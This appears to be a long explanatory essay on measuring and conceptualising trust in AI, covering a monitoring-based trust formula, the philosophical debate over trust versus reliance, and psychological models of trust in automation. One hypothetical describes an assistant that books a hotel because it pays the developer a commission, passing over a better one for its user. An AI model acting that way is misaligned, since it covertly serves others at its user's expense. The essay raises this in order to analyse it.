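This integral is the area under the curve 1/S between no monitoring and *m*. It divides money by money, so the result is a pure number, the same in dollars or pounds. The paper criticizes Taddeo's formula for e-trust because it does not explain how measures as different as monitoring and belief combine into a pure number.

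When q = 2, trust has a simple form:

t = 1 / (1 + I(m))

As *q* approaches 1, it becomes an exponential decay instead:

t = e^(−I(m))

In both cases trust starts at 1 and approaches zero as monitoring grows without limit. The paper treats the result as a percentage of full trust, which it defines as trust with no monitoring. It justifies the equation as the simplest one that uses only stakes, monitoring and trust and has the right units. Choosing an equation this way is convenient, but it gives no evidence that people's trust falls as the equation predicts.

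### Claire and her team

The paper's worked example concerns Claire, a chief executive whose employees are about to start an innovation project. She expects to gain $150,000 if they complete it and lose $100,000 if they fail. She thinks that enough supervision would make success certain. For cases like hers, the paper suggests a perceived-reliability function that rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%.

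To draw the line, a researcher only needs to ask Claire how confident she would be with no monitoring. Her answer is 60%, so her unmonitored stakes are 0.6 × $150,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 = $50,000. In the paper, this figure is ε (epsilon). Along the straight line, each dollar of monitoring adds one dollar to the stakes, so S(m) = m + ε until she is certain.

Claire plans $65,000 of monitoring, which raises her confidence to 86% and her stakes to $115,000. The integral is the natural logarithm of 115,000/50,000, or about 0.83, and with q = 2 her trust is 1/1.83, or about 0.55. She is confident that the project will succeed, but her trust is only slightly more than half of full trust because so much of that confidence depends on supervision.

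The table adds two variations. In one, Claire plans less monitoring. In the other, she plans the same amount but starts with more confidence in her team.

| Confidence without monitoring | Planned monitoring | Confidence with monitoring | Stakes | Trust (q = 2) | Trust (q near 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $65,000 | 86% | $115,000 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 60% | $30,000 | 72% | $80,000 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
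| 80% | $65,000 | 100% | $150,000 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The first two rows illustrate M1. When Claire monitors her team less, she is less confident of success but trusts the team more. The first and third rows illustrate M2. In the third row, she reaches certainty after spending $50,000, so the last $15,000 of checks doesn't make success more likely, but it still lowers her trust.

The formula depends only on the proportions between the sums of money, so a much smaller job with the same proportions gives the same trust. Suppose a correct fix from a coding agent is worth $150 to a shop, a faulty one costs $100, and an engineer has 60% confidence in the agent's unchecked work. If he plans $65 worth of review and thinks it would raise his confidence to 86% along the same straight line, his trust is again 0.55. Jonas, who tests everything the agent writes, had no trust in it under the incremental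 model, but he has some under this formula as long as he expects to gain from using the agent.

The formula measures the trust in Claire's plan but doesn't explain why she chose to spend $65,000 on monitoring. Because each dollar of monitoring adds one dollar to the stakes, her expected gain after paying for monitoring is $50,000 whether she spends nothing or any amount up to $100,000. A chief executive who cared only about money would have no reason to prefer one of these plans.

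### When reducing monitoring pays

In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) address that question for partners who deal with each other repeatedly. In their model, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat in every round, and checking what the other did reduces a player's payoff. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy copies the partner's last move, and so has to check every round. A player using the trusting strategy starts the same way, but once the partner has cooperated more often than cheated by a set margin, the player cooperates without checking in most rounds. If an occasional check reveals that the partner cheated, the player returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. The model also includes a strategy designed to exploit trusting players by cooperating until they trust and then cheating.

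Players tend to copy strategies that earn more, so successful ones spread. Perret and colleagues found that the trusting strategy increased cooperation most where the temptation to cheat was strong. It had the least effect in games where players mainly needed to coordinate. But when players sometimes cheated by mistake, trust helped in those games too, because a player who isn't checking on the other doesn't retaliate against a mistake.

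This result gives a reason for reducing monitoring that does not depend on anyone's feelings. The result applies less well to AI systems that produce lasting work. In the game, an overlooked mistake affects one round, and then cooperation resumes. If an engineer overlooks a mistake in code that calculates sales tax, it affects every later sale.

Perret and colleagues also measure trust differently, by how common the strategies are in which players first monitor their partners and then reduce their monitoring. This measure needs no information about what anyone believes, so it is useful for studying AI agents as well as people. It excludes players who never monitor. Some of them cooperate unconditionally and others always cheat, and it would be odd to say that the cheats trust their partners because they don't check on them.

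### Full trust from people who expect little

In the formula of Loi and colleagues, anyone who relies with positive stakes and plans no monitoring has a trust of 1, because the integral is then zero whatever the person's confidence. If Claire planned no checks, her trust would be 1 at both 60% and 99% confidence. Her stakes would be much greater at 99%, so M2 holds only in the weak sense that greater stakes do not reduce trust.

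The reason is the starting value of 1, which was chosen so that full trust means no monitoring. The starting value could instead rise with the trustor's confidence, and M2 would then hold at zero too. If it equaled her confidence without monitoring, for instance, Claire's trust would start at 0.6 and fall to 0.40 with $65,000 of monitoring. But a person who planned no checks would then no longer automatically have full trust, which is the definition the percentages are based on.

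M2 can also fail when there is monitoring, contrary to the paper's statement that its formula satisfies M2. Another chief executive might have the same possible gain and loss as Claire, but confidence in her team that rises in a straight line from 44% without monitoring to 88% with $65,000 of it. Her stakes at the planned level of monitoring are $120,000, slightly more than Claire's, so under M2 she trusts her team more. But the formula gives her about 0.41 and Claire 0.55, because it also adds up the stakes at every lower level of monitoring, where hers are mostly smaller. The formula satisfies M2 only if greater stakes at the planned level do not come with smaller stakes at lower levels.

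The lower score seems right, since she depends more on supervision than Claire does. If so, the axiom should change and the formula should stay.

The problem at zero monitoring is more serious, because many users of AI systems do no checking. Loi and colleagues anticipate the case of someone who has no alternative to relying on a trustee, can barely monitor it and doubts that it will succeed. They say that her trust should be low, and the formula gives that result as long as she does some monitoring. If she has 41% confidence, faces the same possible gain and loss as Claire, and spends $5,000 on checks, her trust is about 0.48. But if she cannot afford any checks, it jumps to 1. If her confidence then falls by two points, to 39%, her stakes become negative and she has no level of trust, because the theory defines trust only for positive stakes.

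Tom, the shop owner who cannot read code, publishes a coding agent's work without reading it. Priya does the same, but she has good grounds for her confidence in the agent. If both expect to gain, both have a trust of 1. This number doesn't distinguish Tom's deviant simple trust from Priya's paradigmatic trust, though the incremental model could.

Keren suggests a remedy in a footnote. Someone who cannot take precautions can still trust if she would be willing to do without them even if she could take them. A researcher could therefore ask Tom how much he would spend on checking if he could read code, and use his answer for *m*. This would be less certain than a record of what Tom did, but it would separate users who see no need to check from those who can't.

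### People who must check, or must not

Rules cause the opposite problem. If Claire's board required her to spend $65,000 on monitoring every project, her trust could not exceed 1/(1 + 65,000/150,000), or about 0.70, even if she were certain that her team would succeed unsupervised. Loi and colleagues say it is arguably irrational to monitor a trustee when certain of success, but Claire would only be following the board's rule.

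The lung specialist in Ferrario's example is in the same position. Under the formula, his trust can rise as his confidence grows, but only up to a limit set by his hospital's policy. If the policy becomes stricter, his trust falls, even if his opinion of the system has not changed.

A rule can also forbid checking. In Keren's example, an officer worried about distrust in his unit orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a certain private. The sergeant takes no precautions, but only because of the order, so Keren concludes that he may have no trust in the private. Yet the formula gives the sergeant full trust if he thinks the odds are even slightly favourable. Similarly, if a manager tells an employee to accept an AI system's output without review, her employer would be wrong to take her unchecked reliance as a sign that she trusts the system.

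Loi and colleagues recognize that people can have irrelevant reasons for not checking. They write that a threat against monitoring gives the trustor no reason to think the trustee more trustworthy. But they apply this point only to trustworthiness, which they do not try to measure. Their measure of trust counts planned spending whatever the reason for it.

### A goal that a machine may not have

The theory counts a relation as reliance only if both parties share the goal. As the chair example showed, this condition is hard to apply to software. If machines have no goals, the theory can't assign anyone a level of trust in an AI system, even though it is meant to cover artificial agents as well as people.

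However, the condition doesn't affect the calculation. The gain, loss, confidence and monitoring all belong to the trustor, so the result is the same whether or not the trustee wants anything. Ferrario, who later built an account of trust in AI on reliance, drops the condition. The formula then applies to machines, but also to tides and microwave doors.

### Measuring it in practice

To apply the theory, a researcher needs the trustor's estimates of gain, loss and confidence, her planned monitoring and a value for *q*. A company could obtain some of these without a questionnaire, for instance by logging how long its engineers spend reviewing a coding agent's changes. *q* is harder to find, and it affects the result a lot. Claire's trust is 0.43 if *q* is close to 1, 0.55 if it is 2 and 0.61 if it is 3.

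Loi and colleagues propose to estimate *q* by asking Claire how much she would trust her team at two very low levels of monitoring, such as $100 and $200. No one could answer precisely enough, because at $100 her trust would be 0.998006 if *q* is 2 and 0.998004 if it is close to 1. If she rounded both answers to three decimal places, the procedure would give a *q* of −1, which is impossible under the theory. Researchers could avoid this by asking about larger sums and fitting the full formula to her answers. But they would still be asking Claire to put a number on her own trust, which is what the formula was supposed to calculate.

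For a given *q*, the order of the scores is more certain than their size. Claire trusts her team more with $30,000 of monitoring than with $65,000 whichever value of *q* applies. Researchers could test this without knowing *q* by describing both plans to managers and asking under which plan a manager trusts the team more, and under which she is more confident that the project will succeed. The theory predicts that they will pick the $30,000 plan for trust and the $65,000 plan for confidence. In a December 2025 review of the approach, Ferrario wrote that researchers had yet to validate it systematically, and that it still needed to explain how people estimate success.

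## Whether an AI can be trusted or only relied on

The formula of Loi and colleagues assigns a level of trust to anyone who relies on something and expects to gain by it, even if that something is a program. Several philosophers would reject the result whatever the number, because they think that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

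1. Trust, unlike mere reliance, requires a trustee that has good will, moral commitments or responsibility for its actions.
2. AI systems have none of these.
3. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

If this is right, no AI system is trustworthy, however accurate, because something can deserve trust only if people can trust it. The sceptics think a machine can at best be reliable, but they do not conclude that people should avoid AI.

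### The case against trusting machines

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) supports the first premise with two cases. Stan plans to burgle Jane's house and relies on her to leave at nine next Monday, as she has every Monday for a month. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, which Dr Smith has treated for 15 years. When the pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she can relieve it. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane. Hatherley explains the difference by motive. Baier's account of trust requires the trustee to have good will. Russell Hardin's account, which he called "encapsulated interest", requires the trustee to consider my interests because they are mine. An AI system has no motives, so it meets neither requirement.

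The two cases show that reliance is not enough for trust, but they don't show what else trust requires. Jane differs from Dr Smith not only in her motives but also because she doesn't know that Stan is relying on her, and would stay at home if she did. A patient who uses a diagnostic system is in a different position from Stan, because the system's makers built it for people like her.

Hatherley's second argument is about obligation. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust takes on a duty to do what the patient trusts her to do, and she deserves blame if she doesn't try. But if an AI system makes a wrong diagnosis and the patient dies, it would be misguided to blame the system, and people would hold its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Hatherley concludes that trusting an AI makes no more sense than trusting the sun to rise.

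He thinks this will matter for medicine as AI improves. Patients already depend on thermometers and stethoscopes, and this doesn't harm trust because a doctor they trust interprets the readings. But if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have a duty to defer to them. Patients will then depend on something they cannot trust for their most important decisions.

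*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) divides trust into five components. The trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes it is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to its actions. She may feel betrayed if it fails her, and she believes it acts out of good will or commitment to their relationship. Ryan accepts that AI can meet the first three conditions, which make up what he calls the rational account of trust. In his view, it fails the other two because nothing matters to it. Developers could program a system to act as if it were moved by a person's trust, but it would feel nothing towards that person.

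So Ryan also has to show that the rational account is not an account of trust. His example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. On the rational account, the women can trust him, since his record predicts that he will keep treating them well. Ryan thinks they can only rely on him, and that he could disappoint them but not betray them.

The line between disappointment and betrayal is less clear in another example, from the philosopher Herman Tavani. He imagines a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur will not run a red light when his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal because its program left it no choice. Ryan counts this as disappointment, but Baier treated being let down as a sign of trust and contrasted it with mere disappointment.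 By her wording, Tavani did trust the robot, though he may have been wrong to.

DeCamp and Tilburt's *Why we cannot trust artificial intelligence in medicine* (2019) takes the same position. According to Ferrario, all these authors reason that our accounts of trust come from relations between people, that they require mental states, motives or moral obligations, and that AI systems have none. The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Hatherley treats the second as close to obvious, and Ryan, who defends it at length, still needs the first to dismiss the rational account.

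The first premise often rests on how people talk, which is a weakness because many people say that they trust machines. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) offers a better defence, based on what trust is for. Drawing on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, it argues that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable, and that it can do this only if trustees respond to being trusted. On this account, animals and institutions can respond, but narrow AI systems, which are built for particular tasks, cannot. People should therefore trust those who can respond to trust and answer for what they do. This gives a reason for where to draw the line, although sceptics do not all draw it in the same place. Ryan, for example, groups his dog with machines such as lifts.

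### Accounts of trust that a machine can satisfy

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò rejected Hatherley's first premise because they see no reason to assume that trust is always a relation between people. On their account, to trust a medical AI is to rely on it with little monitoring, which doesn't require the AI to have good will. In their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) class this as a rational choice account, one that makes no moral or emotional demands on the trustee.

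Mainz (2023) similarly argues in *Medical AI* that Hatherley considers only accounts of trust between persons, whereas Mark Coeckelbergh has proposed one that also covers artificial agents. As Mainz reports it, calling such an agent trustworthy means that people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. That standard seems too low. A worthless system with good publicity would meet it, because the standard describes perceived rather than actual trustworthiness.

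Mainz also argues against the argument from obligation. In his example, a doctor and his patient are both Jehovah's Witnesses, and the patient will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. The patient refuses it, trusting the doctor not to tell his atheist wife that it was possible, and dies. Mainz finds it implausible that the doctor had a moral obligation to keep quiet, and concludes that trust does not in itself create obligations. Many people would say that the doctor did have an obligation, though something more important may have overridden it. Even if Mainz is right, the sceptics can fall back on the weaker claim that a trustee must be capable of having obligations, wherever those obligations come from, and that a diagnostic program is not.

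*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) adapts part of Hawley's idea of commitment to machines. On their definition, a user trusts an AI system when she accepts vulnerability to its actions and believes that it will keep to a *contract*, meaning a stated way of behaving. The contract might be that the system gives correct answers, protects private data, or treats different groups fairly. The user has to see that something bad could happen, so a loan officer who thinks a credit score cannot be wrong is not trusting it.

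They argue that anyone who discusses trust in an AI must say what the contract is, meaning what the AI is trusted to do. They illustrate this with a hypothetical credit-scoring model that is right about 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed applicants. The two groups are the same size, so overall the model does no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who doesn't know about the pattern has no reason to trust it. An officer who does know can trust it under a narrower contract that covers only salaried applicants.

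Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose two patients trust the same accurate symptom checker, one because of independent test results and the other because of its design. If the developer released a worse version and new tests exposed it, the first patient would trust it less, while the second would trust it as much as before. Only the first patient's trust is warranted. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* explains that this matters even when the results are the same, because a person who trusts a good system merely for its convenience will probably trust a bad one for the same reason.

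The contract account only partly answers the sceptics. On Hawley's account, the trustee is the one who has the commitment. But Jacovi and colleagues say that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, so the user believes that the machine will keep a promise someone else made. A sceptic could reply that the user is relying on the machine and trusting the developer.

Alvarado (2023) gives a more cautious reply in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* He argues that AI can be a candidate only for *epistemic trust*, which people place in something purely as a provider of information. He regards AI as above all a technology for extending what people can know, so he thinks that trusting it in any other capacity may be a confusion. In his view, patients should not model their trust in AI on their trust in doctors as carers, or even on their trust in medicines. Unlike Ryan,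 he accepts that epistemic trust is real trust, but he leaves open whether any AI system deserves it.

### Good will and commitment at one remove

Other authors accept that trust needs something like good will or commitment, and find it in or behind the machine. The boldest of them deny that machines lack it. *Intentional machines*, by Starke and colleagues, defends trust in AI against the charges that it is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous. Their model assesses a system's reliability, its competence and its "intentions", meaning the intentions its developers have built into it. A patient can then ask whether a system's intentions fit her own. If an insurer has built a triage program to keep people away from expensive specialists, a patient has good reason to be wary of it that has nothing to do with its accuracy. But the intention here belongs to the insurer, and the sceptics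 have never denied that people can trust or distrust insurers.

Philip Nickel proposes that trusting a medical AI means giving it *discretionary authority*, or leaving it to settle a question such as a diagnosis. A doctor who checks each of a system's recommendations against the current guidelines does not trust it in this sense, because she keeps the decision for herself. This part of Nickel's account resembles the reduced-monitoring view, but he adds a moral element. As Durán and Pozzi describe it, users have normative expectations about how the system should behave, and its designers have the duty to meet them. This gives the sceptics much of the moral content they asked for without attributing a conscience to a program.

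Nickel's idea has support outside philosophy. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel of experts agreed that trust in health AI means, at minimum, giving a system discretionary power over a specific task, and that trusting leaves a person open to betrayal. If a system cannot betray anyone, any betrayal must come from someone behind it.

Some authors therefore hold that the trust itself is in those people. Durán and Pozzi attribute this view to Margit Sutrop. Ryan, who also accepts it, gives the example of an eBay auction, where buyers rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company and its staff to protect them from fraud. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) treat trustworthiness as a property of a whole network of relations that contains the AI and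 in which people still play a fundamental part. In *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) ask how institutions that use such systems might repair the damage when they have given people reason for distrust.

Interviews suggest that some patients trust an AI tool because they trust the people and institutions that use it. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* found that participants' trust in the AI depended on good past experiences with health professionals and on those professionals' expertise and accountability. One man, Benjamin, talked about successful operations on a hernia, a knee and a shoulder, and about the skilled people at his present hospital. These experiences are some evidence about hospitals, but they bear on whether the software can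 detect cancer only if his hospital tests its tools before using them. Patients who trust an AI because they trust an institution still need good reason to trust the institution.

### Whether reliability is enough

In another reply, Mainz accepts the sceptics' conclusion but asks why it matters, since patients mainly want accurate and consistent results. He compares complaining that a medical AI is not trustworthy to complaining that your beloved vintage sports car doesn't love you back.

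This reply is a good answer to the claim that a lack of good will makes AI a bad diagnostician. It doesn't answer Hatherley's worry that patients would lose something they value in their relationship with a doctor even if diagnoses improved. But that relationship doesn't guarantee good treatment. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients very likely trusted her in the full interpersonal sense, and she was capable of good will and responsibility in a way that no program is, but they had no good reason to rely on her.

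A sceptic and a defender of trust in AI must therefore both explain how people can be justified in relying on a system that nobody fully understands. Durán and Pozzi compare two answers. The first is transparency, which means examining the system's inner workings to see how it reaches its results. The second is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán has helped to develop. On this view, the workings may stay hidden, and people look for other signs of reliability, such as technical tests, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. A pharmacist who cannot follow a neural network's calculations could still be justified in relying on it if it had passed demanding tests on thousands of known drug interactions. How to justify reliance matters more in practice than the choice between the words "trust" and "reliance", and Durán and Pozzi treat it separately from the dispute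 about good will.

The choice of words has some consequences. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that if only agents can be trusted, it also becomes harder to distrust things that are not agents. A woman whom face recognition software has repeatedly misidentified would naturally say that she distrusts it. On a strict agent-only view, she would have to say that it is unreliable or that she distrusts the police who use it. Calling the software unreliable is weaker than what she means, and she may not distrust the police if they bought it in good faith.

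Zanotti and colleagues describe a dilemma for the defenders. If trust is purely epistemic, it is hard to say how a trustworthy AI differs from a merely reliable one. If trust depends on motives and good will, the phrase "trustworthy AI" looks like a category mistake. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, likewise opposes both those who dismiss trust in AI altogether and those who apply the full human concept to it.

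### Ferrario's pragmatic account

Ferrario tries to avoid the dilemma by starting from reliance, which everyone agrees is possible, and asking what people expect of it. He answers that reliance on an AI system should be appropriate, efficient and calibrated.

In one example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to help him decide whether an X-ray shows COVID-19. His reliance on the system starts when he asks for its prediction and ends when he decides whether to follow it. The reliance is *appropriate* if he avoids both over-reliance and under-reliance. He cannot know at the time whether the system is right, since he would not need it if he already knew the correct diagnosis, but researchers can score his decisions later. Appropriate reliance can also be accidental, so it is weak evidence of whether he trusts the system.

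Bob does very well by this measure, but his colleagues do just as well with much less effort. Bob rereads the documentation, seeks second opinions, and has had a data engineer build him an interface that shows when the system was last retrained. His reliance is appropriate but not *efficient*, because he uses up far more time, thought and his colleagues' good will than he needs to. In Ferrario's view, trust measures how efficient reliance is, so when we say that Bob doesn't trust the system much, we mean that his reliance is inefficient. Trust rises when a person monitors less or becomes more confident in the system, as in the formulas of Loi and colleagues.

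The third requirement is that reliance be *calibrated*, meaning that a correct assessment of what the system can do has caused it. This excludes a careless doctor who is accurate and quick only through luck. Ferrario defines trustworthiness as the capability of a system that gives people reasons to rely on it with a high level of trust. This capability includes accuracy, safety, robustness and fairness. He thinks his account also removes a circularity from much engineering advice. Designers are often told to match users' trust to a system's trustworthiness, but neither term is clear without a definition of trust. Ferrario advises them to match reliance to trustworthiness instead.

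Bob's special interface shows how the three requirements interact over time. When Bob uses it, he is monitoring the system, so his trust is lower today. But he also learns how accurate the system is, which may justify fewer checks next month. Calibrated reliance can still go wrong, because even a system that Bob understands well will sometimes make an odd mistake.

The claim that trust measures efficiency holds only when the outcome is good. A patient who follows bad advice without checking it has made little effort, so her trust is high on this account, but she has not been efficient if the advice makes her ill. Her level of trust measures only how little she checked and how confident she was.

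Critics may also feel that Ferrario has changed the subject. Hatherley and Ryan asked whether a machine could have what a trusted friend has, while Ferrario answers a question about how economically people use machines. He expects the complaint that his account leaves out the emotional and moral sides of trust, and replies that the critics are assuming what they need to prove. Anyone who applies a concept from human relations to machines has to justify that choice, including the sceptics, who use the human concept as the standard when they argue that AI falls short. Philosophers also disagree about what trust between people is, so there is no settled concept to apply. Ferrario's own account rests on the two axioms of Loi and colleagues, which he thinks express intuitions that people share whichever theory of trust they hold.

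This is a good reply to the charge that Ferrario misuses the word, but it is less effective against the sceptics' main point. Ryan could accept the whole account and call the result "efficient reliance" without changing position. Bob differs from his colleagues in degree, whereas Stan and Brendan were supposed to differ in kind. Ferrario partly concedes this, since he expects some scholars always to prefer a concept of trust modelled on human relations, and he suggests that trust may turn out to matter less than reliance in dealings with AI. His account is most useful for research, because an experimenter can measure how much Bob checks and how often he is right without first deciding whether software can have good will.

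### Assistants that converse and act

Most of these arguments were written with diagnostic programs in mind, and Ryan explicitly limits his to narrow AI because he considered general AI speculative in 2020. Today's assistants talk about almost any subject and act for their users, sending emails and buying things. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of trust in them. *Competence trust* is trust that an assistant can do what it is supposed to do, and *alignment trust* is trust that it acts in line with the user's interests and values.

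Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to book a hotel for a conference. It finds a clean room near the venue at a fair price, so her trust in its competence was justified. But it passed over a better hotel because the one it chose pays the assistant's developer a commission. Her trust in its alignment was misplaced, and she could not have discovered this by testing how well it searches for hotels.

Alignment trust looks much closer than competence trust to what Baier and Hardin meant by trust, because it concerns whose interests the assistant serves. But Hardin wrote in 2002 that he would not trust an automaton in the usual sense "even if it were programmed to discover and attempt to serve my interests". He would rely on it, perhaps heavily. For him, trust would require the assistant to care about Nadia's interests because they are hers, not just to act on them.

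The argument that AI cannot respond to trust is more open to objection. A thermometer gives the same reading however much depends on it. But if the woman with the headache tells a chatbot that she is about to take ibuprofen on its advice, it may ask what other medicines she takes, and she is safer for having told it. Its behaviour, at least, responds to her trust. A sceptic can say that real responsiveness requires being moved by the thought that someone is counting on you, and that a program has no such thought. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on what goes on inside the machine. If trust is valuable because it helps people cope with vulnerability, it is not obvious why an outward response could not provide some of that help.

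Some accounts that defend trust in AI also fit assistants poorly. Alvarado's epistemic trust fits a chatbot that answers a question about medicines, but Nadia wanted a room, and information was only a means to getting one. The contracts of Jacovi and colleagues fit instructions such as "spend no more than £150", but they fit less well when she delegates because she can't foresee every choice. Nickel's discretionary authority describes her position better than either, since she has left the choice of hotel to the assistant, while its developer still has a duty to make it serve her interests.

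Recent writing on care gives the sceptics new arguments that do not depend on how capable the systems are. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that even an AI that reasoned as well as a doctor could not respond to a patient as a suffering human being, so a patient handed over to it would have no one to entrust with her vulnerability. *Why care resists coding* discusses medical AI that talks to patients, for instance to decide how urgent a case is or to follow up after treatment. It concludes more cautiously that such systems do not straightforwardly take the role of a caregiver, especially when they replace clinicians instead of supporting them. These arguments apply most strongly to a frightened patient who has just received a diagnosis, and have little force for Nadia, who only wants a hotel room.

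### Who is to blame

The dispute makes the most practical difference after something has gone wrong. Ryan mainly fears that calling AI trustworthy will help companies escape responsibility. He is replying to Andreas Matthias, who argued that it can be unjust to hold developers responsible for machines that learn, because nobody has enough control over what such machines do. Ryan thinks this argument is far too convenient for the industry. If a self-driving car crashes because of faulty decision-making, he finds it absurd for the manufacturer to plead that the car acted on its own. Companies might release products more slowly if they had to answer for such harms, and he would accept that.

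Ryan objects for the same reason to the 2019 ethics guidelines from a European Commission expert group, which asked for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people behind it. Hatherley would rename the goal "reliable AI". The new name might discourage people from talking about a faulty product as if it had betrayed them, though it would not settle legal disputes.

Most defenders of trust in AI would not blame the machine either. Nickel assigns the duties to designers, and Jacovi and colleagues say that the contract binds the developer. So if the chatbot's advice on ibuprofen makes the woman ill, nearly every author in this debate would hold a person or a company responsible. They differ over what she can complain about. On Ryan's view, the company has failed in its duty to make a safe product. On the contract view, her complaint depends on what the developer promised.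 If the developer had stated that the chatbot was not for medical questions, a wrong medical answer would not break the contract, so companies would have a reason to promise very little.

Ferrario's account leaves open who is to blame, because he deliberately keeps moral considerations out of the definition of trust. We can use it to say that the woman's reliance was inappropriate, and perhaps badly calibrated. But both judgments describe how she used the chatbot, and a company could easily use them to accuse her of misusing it. Anyone who adopts his account also needs a separate theory of responsibility.

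Rules about blame can also change how people rely on AI. *Why care resists coding* cites Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens's concern that doctors may follow an AI system's advice to protect themselves from legal liability rather than because they are confident in it. Such a doctor, like the sergeant under orders, would leave the system unchecked even though they didn't trust it.

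## What the person and the situation contribute: the three-layer model of trust in automation

Ferrario's lung specialist checks his AI system far more than his colleagues do. Philosophers can describe this difference, but psychologists have to explain it. Psychologists who study automation mostly ask why trust in machines varies, and leave aside whether machines are the sort of thing people can trust. Ordinary speech gives this approach some support. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

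The best-known psychological model divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust comes from the person, situational trust from the circumstances, and learned trust from what the person knows or has experienced of the system. These layers are sources of variation in trust rather than separate kinds of trust, as simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust are. If a nurse has paradigmatic trust in a piece of software, a psychologist could still ask how much of it came from her temperament, how much from the hour of the night and how much from the software's record.

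### Trust as an attitude

The model builds on *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by two engineers, Lee and See. They wanted a single theory of over-reliance on automation, which they call misuse, and under-reliance, which they call disuse. The review opens with examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed an Airbus A320. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill workers, in contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

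Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues had defined it as a willingness, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See prefer an attitude because they draw on a general theory of behaviour by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, but other factors can intervene along the way. For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. Researchers who defined trust as an intention or as behaviour could therefore mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust.

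Suppose Grace, a night-shift nurse in an emergency department, starts using an AI triage tool that suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor, based on symptoms and vital signs. Lee and See distinguish three bases for her trust. *Performance* is what the tool does, including its record of getting the urgency right. *Process* is how it works, for example whether it considers the signs that matter for the patient. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether she is using it for that. These correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in the model of Mayer and colleagues, so a machine's "benevolence" refers to what its designers intended. Trust with only one basis is fragile. If Grace knows only the tool's record, a few bad nights could destroy her trust in it.

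Lee and See also describe how well trust can match a system's capability. Suppose the tool is right for 90% of adults with chest pain and 60% of infants with fever, and Grace sees equal numbers of each. If she expects it to be right for 75% of her patients, her trust has good overall *calibration*. But if she expects 75% for adults and infants alike, it has low *functional specificity*, because she doesn't distinguish between the tool's different tasks. If she notices that the tool does worse with infants but expects 77% for adults and 73% for infants, her trust has poor *resolution*, because a large difference in capability changes her trust only slightly. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. If the tool loses its connection to the laboratory and becomes less accurate, her trust should fall, then recover when the connection is restored.

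### Dispositional trust

In a 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir organized the evidence into the three layers. They covered 127 studies from 101 papers, dated January 2002 to June 2013. In each study, people worked with an automated system to achieve a goal, and researchers measured how trust or related behaviour varied with another factor.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Everett and colleagues report that people high in extraversion, openness and agreeableness tend to trust AI systems more readily. People who readily trust automation can still be good at noticing its failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues with a system whose reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See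 suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but they leave this for others to test.

Trust also varies between countries. A systematic review cited by Everett and colleagues put average trust in AI at 47.39 out of 100 in Spain and 79.80 in Malaysia. Some of this gap may come from who took part or from how people in each country use rating scales. Countries with similar average trust can also differ in what affects it. In an experiment where Americans and Indians had similar levels of trust, Americans trusted algorithms less if they felt the algorithms didn't account for their distinctive traits, while familiarity mattered more to Indians.

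Surveys tend to find higher trust in AI in emerging economies, including India. But in a comparison summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Indian participants trusted the abilities of human advisers more, while participants from the mostly rich OECD countries trusted the abilities of AI advisers more. The differences in overall trust were small. The two results are compatible, because someone can rate AI highly and still rate people higher. Neither is a good basis for saying that one culture trusts machines and another does not.

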